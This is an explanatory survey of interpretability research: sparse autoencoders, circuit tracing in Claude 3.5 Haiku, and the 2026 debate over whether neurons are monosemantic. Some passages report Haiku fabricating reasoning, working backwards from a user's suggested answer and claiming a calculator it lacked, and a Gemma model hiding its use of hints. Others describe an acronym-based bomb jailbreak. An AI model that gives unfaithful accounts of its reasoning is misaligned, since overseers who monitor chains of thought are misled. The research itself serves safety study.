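The tests by Google DeepMind, Kantamneni and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all started with a concept chosen in advance. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. A linear probe, by contrast, needs labelled examples of a concept, such as harmful intent, before it can detect that concept.

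A sparse autoencoder helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The researchers fixed the data before training their probes, so the autoencoder contributed to the probes' excellent score. Autoencoders may not be the only way to find such flaws, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar ones by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

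Newer designs also fix some of the faults. JumpReLU autoencoders keep a feature's strength if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise set it to zero. Their penalty depends on the number of active features, not their strength, so it doesn't push the autoencoder to report 0.9 instead of 1. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about Matryoshka autoencoders, which seem to have substantially reduced absorption. Better scores on the training objective are a weaker sign of progress. The poor results on harmful intent, the 113 tasks and AxBench all came from JumpReLU autoencoders, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues caution that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

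Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders in its safety work in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), its researchers typically start with transcripts of worrying model behaviour and look for the important features that were active, which have included features for distress and for awareness of being tested. They can then use such a feature as a probe on other transcripts or trace how it contributed to an answer, usually with related tools called transcoders. This helps explain behaviour that somebody has already noticed, but it does not rule out unseen behaviour, because that would require a complete dictionary of features.

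Finding the right features is laborious because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. For the Claude Opus 4.6 safety report, Anthropic compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of features. A newer approach averages the residual stream over a whole message and trains the autoencoder on the averages, so each message has only one set of active features.

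The researchers tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features to be the fuller description of a message 77% of the time. But they were less precise, and were enough to pick out the right message from ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the ordinary features.

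## Tracing single answers step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In the Kobe Bryant example, Templeton and colleagues measured how much each feature affected the choice of "Sacramento", but not how the features affected each other. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing those effects in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey and colleagues used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

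### A stand-in for the neurons

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not what the neurons do with them. A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), learns to imitate a layer of neurons by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then study the features instead of the neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts.

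Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. Its prediction for the output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ lists the strengths of the features in layer $k$ and $D^{k \to \ell}$ holds the directions that those features add to layer $\ell$. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but adds up the prediction errors of every layer. Of the 30 million features in Haiku's largest transcoder, about 235 were active on an average token.

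A cross-layer transcoder makes the result shorter to read. The researchers gave a model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", written in symbols. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they got a chain of seven steps in which one Copenhagen feature activated the next. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in the first layer replaced the chain.

Substituting the transcoder for the neurons gives a replacement model, which on its own is a poor copy of the original. In an 18-layer model smaller than Haiku, the replacement model with the best transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had left out prompts where the original was very confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The error in reconstructing the neurons' output was 21.7% for Haiku, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model.

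For each prompt, the researchers therefore make two corrections. They fix the attention weights and some rescaling factors at the values recorded from the original model. At every layer and token, they also add back the difference between the neurons' real output and the transcoder's. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy's features are the right ones.

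### From features to a graph

With attention fixed, the effect of one active feature on another is simple arithmetic. Feature $s$ contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its strength and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how far its output, after passing through the layers between, points in the direction that $t$ detects. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3. The contributions to a feature add up to its total before the activation threshold.

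An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the added-back errors and the most likely next tokens. Each graph explains one output token for one prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers calculate how much each node influences the output along all possible paths, then remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by nine tenths and the behaviour explained by a fifth, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

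They then group related features by hand. For example, when the 18-layer model completed an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered. Feature splitting makes this grouping hard to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve.

Grouping features involves judgment, and the graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues test it on the original model. They set a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength and measure the changes in later features and in the answer. They chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, because the procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore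 treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained the two-step route. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and the Texas and capital-naming features both promoted "Austin". The graph also had a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", so a shortcut seemed to operate alongside the two steps.

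Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give an answer that was not a capital.

In the best test of the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so the Texas features must have supplied the state whose capital the model then looked up. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some required much stronger activation.

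### 36 + 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer, as features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is about 92". The other uses only the last digits, as a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. There is a reason why the model needs such entries. A single feature adds up its inputs, so its total $T$ on a sum is one amount for the first number, one for the second and a constant. It follows that

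$$T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same amounts. A feature that responds to every sum equal to 5 would need positive totals on the left. At least one total on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which the table entries provide.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The route that estimates the answer's size was mostly unaffected, but the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 to 9. This fits the graph well. The matching test fit less well, because suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6 to get the last digit.

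A better reason to believe in the table entry is that it works in other contexts. It is also active when Haiku completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The Donkey Kong transistors had no rule that carried over to other tasks.

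Other accounts of the same arithmetic are possible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers in patterns consistent with the Clock algorithm, with dials for remainders after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Ameisen and colleagues see their own features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, but say these may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation. The tiny XOR networks also had many valid explanations.

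### When the model's explanation differs from the trace

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph contains nothing like it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such hints.

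The mismatch is harmless for a sum, but it matters more for the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which developers often monitor for signs of bad intentions. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. Haiku cannot work out that cosine directly. When the prompt said that the user had got 4 by hand, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 led to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

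Two tests supported this account. Suppressing the features for 4 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8, and changing the suggested answer changed the reasoning to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, Haiku reached 8 regardless of what the user suggested.

Without a hint, Haiku gave an answer and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no calculation, but this is weaker evidence because the graphs are incomplete and may have missed a rough calculation.

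Further training can produce the same gap. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions. The model got 98% right with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints in its reasoning.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Haiku also completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could wait until the last word to choose a rhyme. Anthropic says the researchers expected this and set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

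The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also helped the model choose the earlier word "like" by promoting features for comparisons.

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed the rhyme features instead, the line ended in "jaguar", as TIME reported. They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while activating a "green" feature from another poem, at each token of the prompt in turn. This changed the last word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. For example, a poem about moonlight ended with "the meadow's verdant green" instead of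 "night".

These results are good evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others.

Smaller models seem to behave differently. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding features for a new rhyme worked only at the end of the prompt, next to where the model would write the word, and changed the output appreciably in only two of seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Changing features at the line break did not affect the rhyme.

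Jacopin's way of finding features favours those that directly promote a word, so it could have missed a plan stored in some other form. In another test, which did not depend on features, Jacopin copied the entire residual stream at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The models Jacopin tested therefore keep little or no usable plan at the line break.

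Model size is a plausible explanation. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on activations at the line break detected signs of the coming rhyme in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but not clearly in the smaller ones. But larger models don't necessarily use Haiku's method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traced couplets in Qwen3 models and found that the larger ones began the second line with little planning and activated rhyming features near its end.

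### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

A trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it. Each graph explains one token, so understanding the graphs for every token in a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Many tokens are routine and would not need a graph, but somebody would first have to decide which ones to skip.

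Answers to unusual prompts are especially hard to trace. The researchers asked Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalization. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for safety work because attackers deliberately write unusual prompts.

The graphs also show only active features, but the important question may be why a feature was inactive. In one jailbreak, Haiku had to spell out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words and then explain how to make one. It began to comply and refused a sentence later. The graph could not show why it had not refused at once, so the researchers had to compare it with a graph for a direct request and form their own guess. They guessed that the model had not yet connected the word "bomb" with the request for instructions. When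 they activated a feature for making a bomb on the word "BOMB", Haiku could refuse immediately.

A more basic limitation is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they don't explain why attention heads select particular words. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not why the heads selected it. Similarly, when Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but omits the step that selected the correct option.

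Lindsey and colleagues caution against relying on the method for safety audits. They say it would be quite likely to miss an important computation, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap four months later. An attention head computes its score for a pair of tokens by multiplying numbers from one with numbers from the other. If features describe both tokens, the score breaks down into pairs of features:

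$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i \, b_j \, q_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the features on the current token and the earlier one, and the head's weights determine $q_{ij}$. (Terms for errors and constants make up the rest.) A large term shows which two features drew the head's attention.

In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. In the Aunt Sally sentence, they responded to a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature's influence on where some heads attended, Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

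To make the calculation feasible, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders, trained on the residual stream at every layer. With these, effects that pass through neurons are no longer simple sums, so an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt studied. The method also explains a token's attention score but doesn't fully explain its attention weight, which depends on the other tokens' scores too.

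In preliminary work from November 2025, Anthropic researchers used the method to study how Haiku answers two-option questions. Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model had usually identified it. A feature for refusing and offering an alternative combined with harm-detection features to lower the attention on that option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

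This shows whether a model is withholding an answer or getting it wrong, which we could not tell from its answers alone. The explanation is incomplete, because suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer.

### Cheaper graphs and their labels

Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides one for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as input, though human experts still work out the final circuit.

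Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a graph and then sort the descriptions into groups, which cost 3 to 61 cents per graph. They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions like the Dallas one. In 97 of them, it found a group for the middle step, such as the state. Strengthening those groups made the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

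The questions about capitals are easy cases, because researchers already knew what to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Patel and colleagues also tried an open-ended search of 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia sentences. A second language model picked 10 for people to review, and two were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork".

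A feature's description alone can also mislead. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported two features with almost identical descriptions, both active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the colour codes that programmers use, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green.

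The researchers collected ten sets of similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which tokens and later features each one promoted. Quick grouping reduces the work of reading a graph, but someone still has to run interventions to find out how much each feature affects the answer.

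### Whether the transcoder takes the same steps

A transcoder learns to match the neurons' output, but it may compute that output differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with known steps, where the transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The penalty on active features can encourage this, because a feature that writes directly to later layers can make the intermediate features unnecessary. The study also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

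Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. In the Copenhagen example, single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph left out. The researchers also measured how well the corrected copy predicts the effects of changing a feature. One layer later, the copy's response pointed in much the same direction as the original model's, with a similarity of about 0.8 (1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

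In the Dallas trace, a transcoder that merges steps would tend to hide the Texas step, yet the graph showed it, and swapping Texas for California confirmed it in Haiku itself. The direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin" is more doubtful, because merging the two steps could produce it even if Haiku always went through Texas.

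## The 2026 claim that most neurons already have one meaning

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because a model's own neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. If the neurons were readable after all, nobody would need a second network that might take different steps from the model itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that most neurons have one main meaning and that the famous evidence to the contrary was misread.

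Cammarata helped produce some of that evidence. He worked with Olah on *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that could explain very few of the neurons in a language model.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known example in *Zoom In* is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual interpretation, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that cats and cars share no relevant feature and the neuron just happened to respond to both.

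Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

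Anyone can think of a theme that connects two pictures, so the pool table and the dobermann are better evidence than the cat and the car. It is still unclear how a V shape explains the neuron's response to cat legs, and Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. If the neuron responds more strongly to a cat than to other objects with an equally clear V, "V shape" is only a partial description.

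*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car neuron seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. This is a more serious problem for the old interpretation than the V shape, because storing the car this way is useful only if later neurons retrieve it.

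### How "iy" leads to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things, as a branch grows smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

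In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, concepts could share neurons because they were rarely active together. If real networks work this way, a researcher can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from its main one. If Cammarata is right, the other meanings should be near the main one, and so much easier to find.

He tested the idea on InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons had been interpretable, which he blames on the network's old design. When he retrained it with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The new network had no more neurons than the original, so a shortage of neurons can't be why the original ones were hard to interpret.

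Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

These results are weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, while a language model has to handle huge numbers of rare concepts, and rare concepts are the ones for which sharing neurons is useful.

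### Three audits and their percentages

Cammarata's evidence about language models comes from audits that labelled neurons with the help of other AI models.

| Audit | What it covered | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL | A short description accounts for over half the variation in the neuron's activation | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 random neurons of GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
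| Cammarata, 2026, preliminary | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | About 90% |

In the 2023 audit, GPT-4 described the neurons and scored the descriptions much as researchers do for sparse autoencoder features. The descriptions passed for 5,203 neurons, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. About 7% of all the Qwen3-32B poles had two related jobs instead of a single main one, and Cammarata does not yet understand another 2 to 4%.

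The design of newer models gives a neuron two poles, the positive and negative ends of its activation range, which can respond to different things. A neuron in GPT-2 XL never has an activation far below zero, but one in Qwen3-32B can. The Qwen neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one of them through a function that removes most negative values, and multiplies the results. If the function outputs 2 and the other sum is −1.5, the activation is −3, and the neuron adds −3 times its output weights to the stream.

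The result depends on whether researchers count neurons or poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron responds to French at its positive end and to baseball at its negative end. The neuron has two unrelated meanings, but each pole has only one. In a network made up entirely of such neurons, 0% of neurons and 100% of poles would have a single meaning.

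The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 1.7% and 70% figures both come from audits of GPT-2 XL, so the rise between them must come from better tools, an easier criterion or both. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

The tools were certainly a problem. Cammarata found a neuron in a frontier model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and so did the translated Bengali. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) agree that labelling a neuron in a single pass works badly, but they still think neurons with several distinct concepts are widespread.

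The criterion changed too. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The description "the *Titanic*" is correct for its strong activations but would do worse on a test that included the weak ones. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how far down the range of activations an auditor looks and on what counts as one thing. He would have left the percentage out, but early readers wanted a rough number.

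Even the favourable figures leave many neurons unexplained. If the sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons is typical, about 92,000 of the model's neurons have no single main meaning, with sampling error giving a range of roughly 80,000 to 104,000. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or 1.64 million neurons and 3.28 million poles. Nobody understands two to four per cent of these poles, which is 66,000 to 131,000 poles on up to 8% of the neurons. Another 230,000 or so have two functions.

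### What counts as one meaning

Dean Ball of OpenAI called the day the essay was published possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, though he also wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from that. Many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

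Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network's algorithm and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

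Whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on whether it is judged by the texts that activate it or by its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel and when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The texts that activate the neuron suggest two subjects, religion and hacking, and an automatic description based on them does not mention John, even though the neuron's effect on the output is simply to promote that word.

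"It promotes John" is a good description of the neuron for predicting the next word. It is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a model is thinking about hacking, because the neuron is also active in Bible study. So a neuron can have one meaning in Cammarata's sense and still not separate the things an auditor cares about.

Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This supports Cammarata's claim, but it only covers what a neuron does at a single moment. A neuron could still serve unrelated purposes at different times, as the John neuron does.

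### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts.

They first checked whether weak activations can be ignored. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers the complaint about criteria, since it gives a reason to judge neurons by their strong activations.

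They then grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, based on which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single group, or one that affected the output far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic". One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second use for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions predicted anything:

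- Given only the description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect prediction could have repaired.
- Agents used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

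The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would pass even though it leaves out tornadoes. The 73% comes from a harder test. It shows that the descriptions capture much of what the neurons do, but more than a quarter of the repairable damage depends on something they leave out.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first test on 23 open models. The researchers behind that name allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

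A complete account of one token in that model would therefore involve 286,000 neurons, each with its own description. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token, though it reproduced the neurons' output much less accurately. But explaining one answer may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and presents a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

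Tests by inneratom-ai on two mixture-of-experts models also suggest that neurons looked unusually selective partly because the router sent each expert only certain kinds of token. The researchers have not yet checked whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and they think it may apply less.

### Meaning in combinations

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. He doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, because what matters may be a combination of neurons. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Labelling both neurons correctly would not reveal the plan. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups.

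The example is deliberately absurd, but models do spread information over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. They found that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so someone who saw them all together might be able to work out what the model was recalling.

Groups can also be more useful than individual neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) describes features made of neurons that fire together. These features steered three families of language models better than sparse autoencoder features, and better than the difference between two average activations, which had beaten autoencoders in *AxBench*. Related concepts shared some combinations of neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons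 steered about as well as trained methods but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. That can be true even if 90% of poles have one main function, because knowing what each part does doesn't explain how the parts work together. For example, each transistor in the 6502 chip has a simple, known function, but a list of those functions doesn't explain how the chip runs Donkey Kong.

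Cammarata concedes part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that his news is not a full solution and that how much combinations matter is an open question. In his essay, he responds that explanations constrain each other, as in a crossword, so understanding gets easier as more of the network is labelled. He also suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that matters for safety, since "deception" probably consists of many smaller pieces that nobody would think to look for. He says this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

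Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The residual stream of Qwen3-32B has 5,120 dimensions, and 1.64 million neurons write to it, or 320 per dimension. Their output directions must overlap, so reading a concept from the residual stream would still be difficult even if each neuron had one clear meaning.

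### How to tell the two explanations apart

For both the V shape and the "pr" neuron, somebody found the connection after seeing what the neuron responds to. Language models could probably also suggest a connection for many pairs of concepts chosen at random, so an audit of whether a neuron's meanings are related needs a control group of unrelated meanings.

Researchers could make artificial neurons by taking real neurons with two groups of activating texts and swapping the second groups between them. A judge who does not know which neurons are real would then rate how closely each neuron's two groups are related. Real and artificial neurons should get similar ratings if neurons combine concepts arbitrarily, but the real ones should score much higher if a neuron's second meaning develops from its first.

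This test alone might not be decisive, because superposition can also bring related concepts together, as it sometimes did in the toy model. Running it on language models of several sizes, trained on the same data, would be more informative. Superposition predicts that the real neurons' ratings will fall towards those of the artificial ones as the models shrink and run out of neurons. Recursive generalization predicts that the neurons' meanings will become broader but stay related, as they did in Cammarata's image networks. Copies of each model saved during training would also show whether a second meaning develops through intermediate steps, like "diy", or appears with no connection to the first.

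Researchers at inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. A similar percentage would confirm that the audit is repeatable, but without made-up neurons for comparison, the study could not rule out that the judge sees themes that aren't there.

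## Training a model with few connections so that it can be read

The methods described so far all start with a finished model and try to work out what it does. Developers could instead train a model to be easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI by forcing nearly all the weights of small language models to zero while training them on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*).

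### Why fewer weights should mean fewer jobs

In an ordinary network, which researchers call dense, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained their models much as usual, but after every training step they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each layer's tables and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually removed weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron then has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

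Training a model with few connections should discourage superposition, because overlapping features need many connections. Suppose one neuron writes a concept to the residual stream and three others read it. This takes 40 nonzero weights if the concept is spread over ten of the stream's numbers, but only four if it has a number to itself. A network with few nonzero weights therefore does better when each concept has its own number, as long as there is room. Widening the network adds room without requiring more nonzero weights.

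### Finding the smallest circuit for a task

To check whether the models were simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

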